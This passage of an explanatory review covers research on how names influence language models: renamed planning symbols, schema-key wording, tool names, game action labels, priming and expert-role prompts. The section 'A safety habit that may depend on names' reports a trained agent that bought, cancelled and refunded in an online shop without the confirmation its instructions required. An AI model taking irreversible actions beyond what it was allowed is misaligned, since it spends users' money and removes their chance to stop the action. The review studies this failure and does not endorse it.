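Misleading names lowered scores about as much as garbled ones, so a false meaning seems to do little more harm than no meaning. Both lowered these models' scores by two to six points, much less than changing the problem did. The comparison with changed problems is a little unfair, because another model judged nearly half of them harder than the originals.

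Individual answers changed far more often than the averages suggest. Of the problems they solved with the original names, the models overall failed 35.7% with garbled names and 30.0% with descriptive names, which should do almost no harm. Each model tried each version once, so most of these changes are probably random variation between runs.

A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse than this pattern suggests. Its accuracy on 85 problems fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with garbled names. The drop (*p* = 0.021) is not significant at the 5% level after correction for the four kinds of renaming.

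Models may cope with even stranger changes when the prompt explains them. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes a version in which the question uses the word "most" and the prompt defines it as "least". Hao and colleagues report that leading models in that study were largely resilient to its 13 kinds of change, which also include scrambled text.

### What the remaining gap says about reasoning

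A system that used only the formal rules would perform just as well after the names changed. Classical planners do, but GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks. Language models may therefore still get part of their answers from what the words suggest. QwQ's results support this reading, since its accuracy depended heavily on which irrelevant words the researchers chose. The bias towards believable conclusions also supports it.

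The other reading is that the strongest models can reason formally but do so less well without helpful names. Corrêa and colleagues emphasise that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks written entirely in random strings, which it could hardly have done by matching familiar words. A person would also work more slowly and make more mistakes if blocks were called `adohre`, but this wouldn't show that the person couldn't plan. Renamed programs raise the same question, because models often predict their output correctly, but less reliably than with the original names.

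Researchers could test the two readings by raising the token limit and using replacement names that are short and easy to tell apart. If the loss comes only from extra effort, it should disappear under those conditions. If it remains, the model probably depends on the meaning of the names. Corrêa and colleagues used one kind of replacement and the providers' default output limits, so their results can't show which reading is correct. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loss is small enough that researchers would first need repeated runs to measure it properly.

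## Field names, section tags and tool names

In a planning puzzle, formal rules say what each action does, so a solver can ignore the names. Software built around language models often has no such rules. A program may ask a model for output in a fixed format such as JSON, where each value follows a field name, also known as a key. It may also give the model a list of tools, each with a name and a short description. For a word problem about eggs, the output might look like this:

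```json
{"steps": "Each box holds 6 eggs, so 3 boxes hold 18.", "answer": 18}
```

The program that reads this output uses `steps` only to find the right value, much as a compiler uses a variable name. But the model writes the output from left to right, so `"steps":` is the last thing in its context when it begins the explanation. The field name can therefore affect every token of the explanation, and the explanation can affect the answer.

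This happens even when the model doesn't choose the field name. Many systems use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. If *V* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, the system gives each allowed token the probability

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ_{*u* in *V*} *p*(*u*)

and every other token a probability of zero. Suppose the field `rating` must contain a whole number, and the model gives "good" a probability of 50%, "4" 30% and "5" 20%. Blocking "good" leaves "4" with 60% and "5" with 40%. The format rules out words, but the balance between 4 and 5 still depends on the context, including the field name. At the field name itself, the format usually allows only one continuation, so the system in effect inserts the name and the model carries on from there.

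### A whole instruction as a field name

Yifan Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, measured how much the wording of a key can matter. The experiment used seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder Math500. The output always had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The key for the reasoning field was either `steps` or the sentence "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

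The key appears in the prompt's description of the format and in the format that the decoder enforces. Le put the long key in neither place, in one or in both. The models always took the most probable allowed token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Neither | Enforced format only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 79.38 | 77.63 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
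| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 69.83 | 77.03 | 76.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 89.76 | 88.93 | 91.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53 | 76.35 | 82.18 | 82.79 |

Changing only the enforced key raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in two. Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 9.8), while Llama-3.2-3B lost 12.1 (9.0 to 15.1). All seven intervals exclude zero, though Le did not adjust them for the number of tests.

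The results on Math500 were weaker. Only two of the seven effects of the enforced key had intervals that excluded zero, and both were losses. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 4.2 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 41.8% to 24.0%, although the same change had raised its accuracy on GSM8K by more than six points.

### When the prompt and the format disagree

To find out whether the two placements simply add up, Le calculated an interaction term:

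interaction = *R*(both) − *R*(prompt only) − *R*(enforced only) + *R*(neither),

where *R* is the accuracy in each setting. For Llama-3.2-3B, the enforced key alone cost 12.05 points and the prompt alone gained 2.96. If the effects added up, using both would give 60.50 − 12.05 + 2.96 = 51.41%. The actual accuracy was 68.46%, so the interaction is about 17 points. For Qwen2.5-7B it is about −3.9, because using both did less good than the two separate gains would suggest.

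Le attributes these figures to two channels of instruction that can reinforce, duplicate or interfere with each other. The figures could also reflect mismatched keys. In the two middle columns of the table, the prompt describes one key and the decoder forces the model to use another. The interaction term is the total for the two settings in which the keys match minus the total for the two in which they differ, so it also measures the effect of a mismatch. Llama-3.2-3B may have lost 12 points because its output contradicted the format in the prompt, rather than because the long key itself lowered its score.

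Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem, because the key is the same in both places. It is also closest to consistent renaming. On GSM8K, six of the seven models did better with the long key, and the changes ranged from −2.0 to +14.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 8 points instead of losing 12. On Math500, six models again did better, with changes from −3.8 to +5.6 points. But a mismatch doesn't always lower scores, since Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on GSM8K in both mismatched settings than in either matched one.

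Some of the effects also depended on the sampling temperature. Le repeated the experiment three times at a temperature of 0.8. On GSM8K, the effect of the enforced key was still about +7.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and −13.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, but for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it changed from +6.4 to −13.4. Testing this model at only one temperature could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the key.

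Le also derived a condition under which a helpful key is guaranteed to remain helpful when the decoder enforces the format. The condition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which measures how far the format rules change the model's probabilities for the value. The rules can change expected accuracy by at most √(*D*/2). If *D* is 0.02, the limit is 0.1, or 10 points. The limit applies to each key separately, so in this example the long key would need an advantage of more than 20 points without the rules to guarantee that some advantage remains with them. Le did not measure *D* or test the models without format rules, so the condition can't explain why particular models gained or lost.

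The study is good evidence that models respond to the text in a key. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary field names, because the long key is a complete instruction to reason step by step. Le did not compare `steps` with other short names such as `reasoning`, `notes` or `field_1`. All seven models are also small and date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Short field names and database columns

Wu, Wang and colleagues replaced tool argument names such as `location` with short ones such as `p1`, and three small models then used the listed names much less often. This result doesn't show whether the models supplied the right values. To test that, a study could define a field in the prompt, shorten only its name and check whether the value is still right.

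Both questions arise when a model writes a database query, because it must choose the right columns and copy their names exactly. Suppose a table of orders has the columns `customer`, `ordered_on`, `shipped_on` and `total`, and a user wants the value of all orders placed in March. A correct query would be:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE ordered_on BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
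```

If the columns were called `c1` to `c4` instead, the model could probably recognise the two date columns from a few sample rows, but it might be unable to tell which held the order date. A fair test would therefore describe each column in the prompt.

Swapping the names `ordered_on` and `shipped_on`, while keeping each field's description correct, would test for a directional effect. A model that followed the names would add up the orders shipped in March, which usually gives a different total. The researcher should compare query results rather than query text, because the correct text changes with the names.

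### Tags around parts of a prompt

Long prompts often use tags to mark their parts, for example by putting a document between `<contract>` and `</contract>`. These are often called XML tags, after the markup language they imitate. The tags show where the document begins and ends, give the instructions a way to refer to it, and describe what it contains. Replacing them with `<s1>` and `</s1>` removes only the description.

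Experiments on prompt format mostly vary the boundaries between parts of a prompt rather than the words that label them. Sclar and colleagues kept the words in field labels the same but changed their capitals, separators and spacing, and sometimes found large effects. When Chen, Qian and colleagues put neutral labels around a request to call a tool, their three models' scores hardly changed. Neither result supports a preference for one tag name over another. To test tag names, a researcher would have to keep the tags in the same places and change only the name, both in the tags and wherever the instructions refer to it.

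Some tags, such as `<signed_contract>` and `<untrusted_text>`, also contain a fact about the text, so replacing them would change the task unless the prompt included that fact elsewhere. The tag's wording should matter less when the text itself shows what it is. A model can recognise a contract from its clauses, but it may not be able to tell whether a list of sentences contains examples to imitate or mistakes to avoid.

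### Choosing among equivalent tools

A field name is usually fixed in advance, whereas a model with several tools chooses which tool's name to write. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied this choice in cases where it shouldn't matter. They took ten groups of five tools, such as five weather services, from an online marketplace. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools could handle. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list of tools so that each tool came first once.

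They measured preferences with total variation distance. For *K* tools, where the model chooses tool *i* in a share *P*ᵢ of cases, the distance from an even split is

δ = ½ Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|.

Suppose a model chooses five tools 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the time. An even split would be 20% each. The differences are 40, 0, 10, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 80. The distance is half of that total, 40 points or 0.40, so 40% of the choices would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With five tools, the highest possible distance is 0.80, for a model that always chooses the same one.

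All seven models clearly preferred some tools over others. Their average distance from an even split ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This figure excludes any preference for a position in the list, because a model that always took the first tool would choose all five equally often over the five rotations. Blankenstein and colleagues measured position preference separately and found it was strongest in DeepSeek, at 0.50.

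To find out what caused the preferences, they changed the tools' names, descriptions and parameter descriptions and measured how far the choices moved. The same formula measures this shift if the shares before the change replace 1/*K*. Suppose changing the names in the example moved the shares to 50%, 25%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The differences from the original shares are 10, 5, 0, 0 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.10.

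These tests covered only Gemini and GPT-3.5. Scrambling the tools' names, descriptions and parameter descriptions together shifted the models' choices the most. Scrambling the descriptions and parameter descriptions but keeping the names moved Gemini's choices by 0.45 on average. Scrambling only the description of each group's most popular tool moved them by 0.42, and swapping that description with the least popular tool's moved them by 0.34.

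Changing only the tools' names had smaller and less consistent effects than changing their descriptions. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced all the names with random 20-character strings, shuffled them within each group of tools, or scrambled only the most popular tool's name. In some groups the models' choices hardly changed, and in others they shifted in no clear direction. GPT-3.5 was less sensitive overall, but it too responded more to descriptions than to names.

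The shifts from changing descriptions are much larger than the variation between runs. Across repeated experiments, the standard deviation of the average shift was at most 0.084, less than a fifth of Gemini's average shift of 0.45. A small shift after a change of names is harder to interpret because total variation distance can't be negative, so even two runs with identical names will show some distance. If a model chose among five tools at random and each run contained 500 independent choices, the expected distance between two runs would be about 0.05. A small naming effect should therefore be compared with the distance found by rerunning the unchanged prompts, not with zero.

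Names might matter little here because several tools in a weather group are likely to have "weather" in their names. Such names barely distinguish the tools, while the descriptions give more detail about what each one offers. Names could matter more if the tools did different things or had no descriptions, so the result applies to competing versions of the same service and may not hold for tool names in general.

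Descriptions also only partly explain which tools the models choose. Swapping two tools' descriptions reversed the tools' popularity in one group and had almost no effect in another. A regression on seven features, such as how closely a tool's description matched the request, explained less than 40% of the variation in how often each model chose each tool. When nearly all the meaningful text was removed, Gemini's choices became less even, with a distance of about 0.42 to 0.43 from an even split.

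Familiarity from training may be another cause. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool. With the same prompts, the model then chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. The training text repeated both the tool's name and its description, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the name.

The wording of a description can also affect whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on which of three descriptions it received. Qwen2.5 72B's call rate on one set of tasks varied by 99 points across several wordings of the prompt. The variation disappeared when the same sentence replaced the output-format instruction at the end of each wording. As with the long key in Le's experiment,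 a detail of the format had changed what the model did.

### Renaming an agent's tools

Names might matter more to a model that has practised with a particular set of tools. In *EO-Gym*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about satellite images using 35 tools, including ones that fetch older images of a place or switch to radar. Training raised its single-attempt success rate from 42% to 65%. They then renamed every tool at test time to check whether the model had just memorised the names.

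| Measure | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 65% | 66% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 74% | 75% |
| Attempts that used all the expected tools | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Calls compared with the reference solution | 2.51 times | 2.50 times |

The test used 1,436 tasks. The 95% interval for the model's success rate on one attempt was 63% to 68% with the original tool names and 64% to 69% with the new ones, so renaming the tools is very unlikely to have had a large average effect. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model had learned what the tools do rather than memorised their names.

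That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but the test was fairly easy. The model was given only the tools relevant to each task, not all 35, so it had fewer ways to choose wrongly. The test also covered only one small model and one set of new names. If those names were good descriptions, the model could have used their meaning. Random strings would rule that out, and swapping the names of two tools would show whether the model follows a name when the description contradicts it. In experiments mainly about steering tool choice through internal activations, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that two of three small models still chose the right tool every time when the tools had numbers for names.

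*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes a version for testing the effect of tool names. An agent sends messages, edits contacts and sets reminders on a simulated phone. There are 129 basic scenarios, each in eight versions. One version gives the tools less informative names but keeps their descriptions, and it also adds three tools that the task doesn't need. Other versions scramble the descriptions or add unnecessary tools. The right comparison for the renamed tools is the version with three unnecessary tools and ordinary names, because a comparison with the basic scenario would mix the effect of the names with the effect of a longer list.

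*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on all eight versions. Agents based on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 each made 387 attempts per version, three for every scenario. The study examined when it helps to have a second model review a tool call before the agent makes it. Its analysis accounted for whether a scenario contained scrambled text, but it reports no separate scores for scrambled names, so it gives no estimate of the naming effect. Comparing the agents' scores on the two relevant versions could provide one.

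### A safety habit that may depend on names

A tool name could also trigger a habit that a model learned in training. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) describe a possible case in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They trained Qwen3-4B as an office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks. Its instructions were to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, such as deleting an event or sending an email. In 498 office tasks, the model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation before this training, and the first trained version took none.

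The researchers then gave the models 547 tasks in an online shop, where the irreversible actions were buying, cancelling and refunding. The same rule applied, but the 17 shop tools shared no names or arguments with the office tools. The main trained version completed 83% of the tasks, compared with 74% for the untrained model. But it took 24 irreversible actions without confirmation, while the untrained model took seven. When the task was to buy something, every trained version in this comparison paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases.

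Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that training had attached the habit of asking to the names of the office tools. This would fit Li and Webb's experiments, in which small transformers came to rely on a word itself if it always had the same role in training. The model's more general habit of asking before a purchase, which it had before training, had apparently weakened.

To prevent this, the researchers trained another version in which a third of the office examples used synonyms for the tool names. The tool descriptions also stated whether each action was irreversible. The table compares this version with others on the shopping tasks.

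| Version of Qwen3-4B | Irreversible actions without confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7 |
| Main training | 24 |
| Synonyms for tool names, with effects stated | 19 |
| Examples of declining when a needed tool is missing | 42 |
| Examples of declining when the tools don't fit the request | 64 |

The fall from 24 to 19 is not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that adding two sets of synonyms to a third of the examples was not enough, and they point to Hammer, an earlier model whose developers hid function names during training to prevent a similar dependence. Even a clear improvement would not have shown whether the names or the descriptions mattered, because this version changed both.

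The last two rows suggest that names are at most part of the explanation. Those versions kept the original office names and added examples of when not to call a tool, yet the number of unconfirmed actions rose much further. The shop also differed from the office in its arguments, data and kinds of request, any of which could have weakened the habit.

Three other small models showed the same pattern. Before training, they each took one or two irreversible actions without confirmation, and afterwards they took 6, 39 and 45. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained versions completed few of the shopping tasks. Phi-4-mini, for instance, made less than one tool call for every two tasks, so it had few chances to take an irreversible action.

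The researchers could use the test from *EO-Gym* to distinguish between these explanations, by giving the trained model the same office tasks and descriptions and changing only the tool names. If the model stopped asking before sending an email, the habit would depend on the names. Otherwise, the result would come from the other differences between the office and the shop.

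## Names of games, actions and roles, and the comparison with priming

Economic games give a cleaner test of whether a name changes behavior than an office or online shop does, because a payoff table fixes the consequences of every choice. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose between two actions at the same time and their points depend on both choices.

| | Other player picks action 1 | Other player picks action 2 |
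|---|---|---|
| You pick action 1 | 3 points each | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You pick action 2 | You get 5, the other gets 0 | 1 point each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, action 2 gives a player more points than action 1 whatever the other player does, but if both players choose it, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both choosing action 1. Game theorists call action 1 "cooperate" and action 2 "defect". An experimenter could also call them J and F, or "cooperate fairly" and "exploit the other person". A program that chose the best move from the payoffs alone would play the same way under all three pairs of names.

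### Why a loaded name can be information

A person may have good reason to pay attention to the names. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* points on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is always better, by an average of 1 + *p* points, so in a single round a player who cares only about points can ignore *p*.

But many people dislike taking advantage of someone who cooperated. If that feels as bad as losing *g* points, defecting is worth only 1 + 4*p* − *gp*, and cooperating is better when

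*p* > 1/(*g* − 1).

For *g* = 3, the threshold is 50%, so a name that raises this player's estimate of *p* from 40% to 60% changes the best choice, even though the payoffs and the player's feelings about them stay the same.

In a repeated game, expectations about the other player matter even to a player who wants only points. Suppose the other player cooperates first and then copies your last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating in all ten earns 30.

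A model that cooperates more in a "Community Game" may therefore be using the name as evidence about the other player. A verb such as "exploit" instead expresses a judgment of the action, and it may suggest how the prompt's writer wants the model to behave. The letters J and F come closest to labels that only identify an action.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

The best-known experiment of this kind on people is *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Liberman, Samuels and Ross. American college students played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. In the first round, about a third of the Wall Street Game players cooperated, compared with about two thirds of the Community Game players. The name also affected cooperation over the whole game, and a second experiment with Israeli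 pilots found an effect in the same direction.

People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. They had also expected the name to matter far less than it did.

Later experiments tested why names matter. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) describes a 2012 experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues that used the names Community Game and Stock Market Game. In one version, both players chose at the same time. In the other, the second player saw the first player's choice before deciding, so the name should affect the second player only if it changes what people want, not just what they expect the other player to do. Ellingsen and colleagues found no effect of the name in this second version and concluded that names change beliefs rather than preferences. Finding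 no effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

Goerg and Rand (2025), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, report a pattern that fits this explanation. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and has no need to predict what the other will do. Results in the wider literature on framing are mixed, even in direction, so the doubling that Liberman, Samuels and Ross found is probably not a typical effect size.

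Economists distinguish light framing, which changes only labels, from heavy framing, which also adds a story or makes demands on the players. Most experiments on language models use heavy framing.

### The same payoffs in different words

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four games in five settings, with 300 runs of each combination. The settings included a summit between two heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives and a chat between friends. In the chat between friends, GPT-4 always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other settings, its choice depended mostly on the payoffs.

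GPT-3.5 mostly defected whatever the prompt contained. Lorè and Heydari describe it as highly sensitive to context, which is true only in comparison with its sensitivity to the payoffs. They measured how much each setting and each game contributed to a statistical model of the choices. For GPT-3.5, each of the five settings contributed more than any game, but no contribution exceeded 0.016, compared with a maximum of 0.186 for GPT-4.

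These settings change much more than names, since each one gives the model a role, a relationship and a purpose. GPT-4 defended cooperating with a friend by citing the long-term value of the relationship. This contradicted the description of the game, but it is a sensible inference from the word "friend".

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, varied the context even more. They had a model write short stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, then asked three models what they would do. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Moving the stories from the real world to an imaginary one did not change its average cooperation rate, but its cooperation fell from 98% to 37% in stories about allies in fifth-century politics. Each story appeared twice with the letters A and B swapped, so a preference for one letter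 can't explain these results. But "ally" describes the other player's relationship to the model, so it is more than a label. The stories also described the payoffs only in words, and some may not have kept them in the order that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing names alone. In each of 30 runs per prompt version, two copies of a model played ten rounds with the payoffs in the table above. The standard prompt named the game and called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version called them cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting the other person for personal gain. A third version kept the standard action names but described cooperating as safer and defecting as riskier. The results table shows how many percentage points each version changed the cooperation rate,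 with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Model | Moral names | Risk wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3* | +4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2* | −6.7* |

Only GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to the moral names, and it did so in the direction they suggest. Part of the effect came from the two copies of the model influencing each other. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies instead, the same wording change shifted its cooperation by 11.7 points on average.

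Even this comparison changes more than the names. The moral prompt also leaves out the words "Prisoner's Dilemma", which may cue the textbook advice to defect. A cleaner test would keep or remove the name of the game in both versions. The risk wording also adds a claim that is arguably wrong, because the worst result is 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The scoring could also have affected the results, since the program recorded any answer it couldn't read as a defection.

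The size of the effect is uncertain for another reason. In a separate test of how to present the model's persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was in plain prose. The test of names used the same persona and found a 19.3-point rise in cooperation, which is impossible from a starting rate of 98.2%. The two tests must have differed in something else that affected cooperation.

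That persona test produced much larger changes than the names did. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the prose description of a strategic player who looks for patterns to exploit as four bullet points, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. They treat this as a change of format, but the bullets also turned a passing mention of staying competitive into a separate instruction. When the same four instructions were in a table, cooperation was 97.0%, so the instructions alone can't explain the fall. The table also gave each instruction a label, such as "Goal" or "Style", and the experiment doesn't separate the labels' effect from the layout's. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally often with the bullets and the table, and much less than with the prose, as one would expect if the instructions mattered and the layout didn't.

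### Letters instead of names

Researchers comparing models can try to remove the influence of names. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. For each trial, Affonso randomly chose the order of the options and one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F or Q and X, to label the actions.

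A model's preference for one letter cancels out in the average if each letter of a pair marks cooperation equally often, as it does when answer options are swapped. Random labels also hide the naming effect unless the researcher reports results separately for each label.

Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model received labels drawn in the same way, so loaded action names can't account for the gap. But models can still recognise the game when the actions are labelled with neutral letters. In the sample answers that Affonso prints, models that saw only J and F wrote about cooperating and defecting before they chose a letter. They had recognised the dilemma from its payoffs and supplied the usual names themselves, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld despite random strings. Affonso also planned to test different cover stories but did not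 do so at scale.

When labels are fixed, a result can have several possible explanations. In Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four games in which the two actions were always called A and B. In some runs, the players exchanged a short, non-binding message before each choice, which game theorists call cheap talk. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

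Messages also made the players choose A more often, by 18 to 23 points depending on the game. In every game, both players did better if both chose A than if both chose B, so the messages may have encouraged cooperation. But A was the first option in the instructions and in the list of payoffs, and Sobotka and colleagues found that models can prefer the letter A itself. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they never swapped the labels or reversed the order, and call this an unresolved question.

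They do give one argument against a preference for a letter. A player with such a preference would stay with that letter, but two of the models alternated between A and B almost perfectly when there were no messages. The argument is good for those runs, but it doesn't apply to the runs with messages, where players mostly settled on A.

The study also used six settings that change more than names. In one, the other player is a close friend and the points measure personal satisfaction. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and significantly increased it in five, all involving the friendship or the workplace setting.

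### What priming means in people

Writers sometimes call the influence of names on a model "priming". In psychology, priming means that something a person has just seen or heard influences a later response. The term covers several effects, and some are supported by much stronger evidence than others.

The finding that people recognize related words faster is well established. In 1971, Meyer and Schvaneveldt showed people pairs of letter strings and asked whether both were real words. The average response took 855 milliseconds for related pairs such as "bread" and "butter", and 940 milliseconds for unrelated ones. Structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence pattern one has just heard, also has strong support.

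In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows made a much bolder claim, that incidental words can change what people do afterwards. They had students put scrambled sentences in order. For half the students, the sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida". These students then took about 8.3 seconds to walk down a corridor, compared with 7.3 seconds for the others. They ran two such experiments, each with only 30 participants.

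Doyen and colleagues repeated the test in 2012 with 120 participants, timed the walk with infrared sensors, and found no difference in speed. In a second experiment, they gave the experimenters different expectations, and the words slowed participants only when the experimenter expected them to walk slowly. Other well-known claims of this type also failed in larger replications.

The name of a game differs from the primes in the walking experiment because the experimenter announces it openly and it is relevant to the choice that follows. The walking experiment's failure to replicate is therefore not a reason to doubt the result of Liberman, Samuels and Ross, which should be judged by its own replications.

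### Priming in generated text

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested whether models reuse sentence patterns and words in the text they write. English commonly describes a transfer either with a preposition ("The woman gave the book to the man") or with two objects in a row ("The woman gave the man the book"). The researchers gave seven base models one such sentence, followed by the beginning of another, such as "The lawyer saved the", and classified how the models finished it. The table shows the range across the seven models.

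| Sentence before the unfinished one | Completions with a preposition | Completions with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7–10% | 1–4% |
| The other pattern | 18–22% | 4–5% |
| Same pattern, unrelated words | 24–31% | 7–12% |
| Same pattern, one noun repeated | 31–38% | 17–28% |

The second and third rows give the fairest test of structure, because the earlier sentence describes a transfer in both but follows a different pattern in each. All seven models reused the pattern more often than chance would explain. The effect grew when the unfinished sentence repeated a person from the earlier one. That makes the story more coherent but also repeats a word, so the researchers can't tell which caused the increase.

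Completions that reused the pattern were also closer to the first sentence in meaning and shared more words with it. For Phi-2, average similarity in meaning was 0.36 for these completions and 0.26 for the others, even when the two sentences were unrelated. Some of this overlap is almost automatic, since a sentence that copies "gave the book to" is likely to describe another transfer and to contain "to". Pucci and colleagues don't claim that one kind of repetition causes the other. An automatic classifier sorted the completions and agreed with human labels on 86% to 90% of them. In a smaller set labelled by hand, the effect of unrelated sentences was mostly too small to be significant.

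The cheap-talk study includes a test closer to Bargh's claim. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games up to a player's choice and inserted four trivial statements, such as that grass is green. They introduced the statements either as extra unrelated text or as a message from the other player. They then used the model's probabilities to calculate how likely it was to change its action between rounds. The table shows the change in that likelihood, in percentage points, compared with no text.

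| Model | As unrelated text | As the other player's message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −7.4 | +8.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | −4.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.6 | +6.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −2.4 | +10.9 |

Irrelevant words changed later choices in all four models, although the direction varied. The researchers replayed the same recorded games and changed only the inserted text, so an experimenter's expectations can't have caused this. The difference between the columns comes from the label attached to that text, and it had the same direction in every model. But this label also adds information, because a partner who answers a strategic question with remarks about grass may well be harder to predict.

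### How far the comparison holds

The effects of names on models most resemble the well-supported kinds of priming. A function called `count_overdue` makes "overdue" more probable in a model's summary, just as "bread" makes "butter" easier for people to recognise. The copying of sentence patterns is a closer match, since researchers measure it in much the same way in people and models.

The effect of a name in a prompt differs from word priming in people in several ways. Priming usually fades quickly and appears as a difference of milliseconds in response time, while a name stays in the prompt, where a model can attend to it directly thousands of tokens later. A model can also use a name as evidence or as an instruction, which is closer to reading than to priming.

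Replication also differs, because researchers can give a model the same prompt a thousand times with no memory carried over from earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. The model's training data probably also includes descriptions of the classic experiments. If it cooperates more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, it may be reproducing a published result. A new pair of names with similar associations would be a better test.

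### Does calling a model an expert help?

Many prompting guides recommend starting with a line such as "You are an expert physicist". This line gives the model a role but no facts about the problem. If it made answers more accurate, it would be one of the easiest ways to improve a prompt.

Some early results supported the idea. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), Kong, Zhao and colleagues raised ChatGPT's accuracy on a set of algebra problems from 53.5% to 63.8%. Besides naming a role, their prompt included a reply in which the model accepted it. They suggest that the role led the model to reason step by step. Newer models often do this without being asked, so they have less to gain from being given a role.

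Larger tests have mostly found no benefit. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with models from four families. Adding a role did not improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Accuracy rose when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, but chance would produce the same effect. A model that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, and here it had 162 tries. Their methods for picking the best role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

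Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested the belief more directly in *Playing Pretend*. They gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference to accuracy, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was an expert in the wrong field made little difference, though it sometimes lowered accuracy. Roles that implied little knowledge, such as a toddler or a layperson, often lowered it.

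The results for low-knowledge roles show that the title affects models' answers. Telling a model to be a toddler can make it use less of what it learned in training, so its answers change in the direction the title suggests. A physicist role can't add knowledge that training didn't provide, and it can improve answers only if the model would otherwise have made less use of what it learned.

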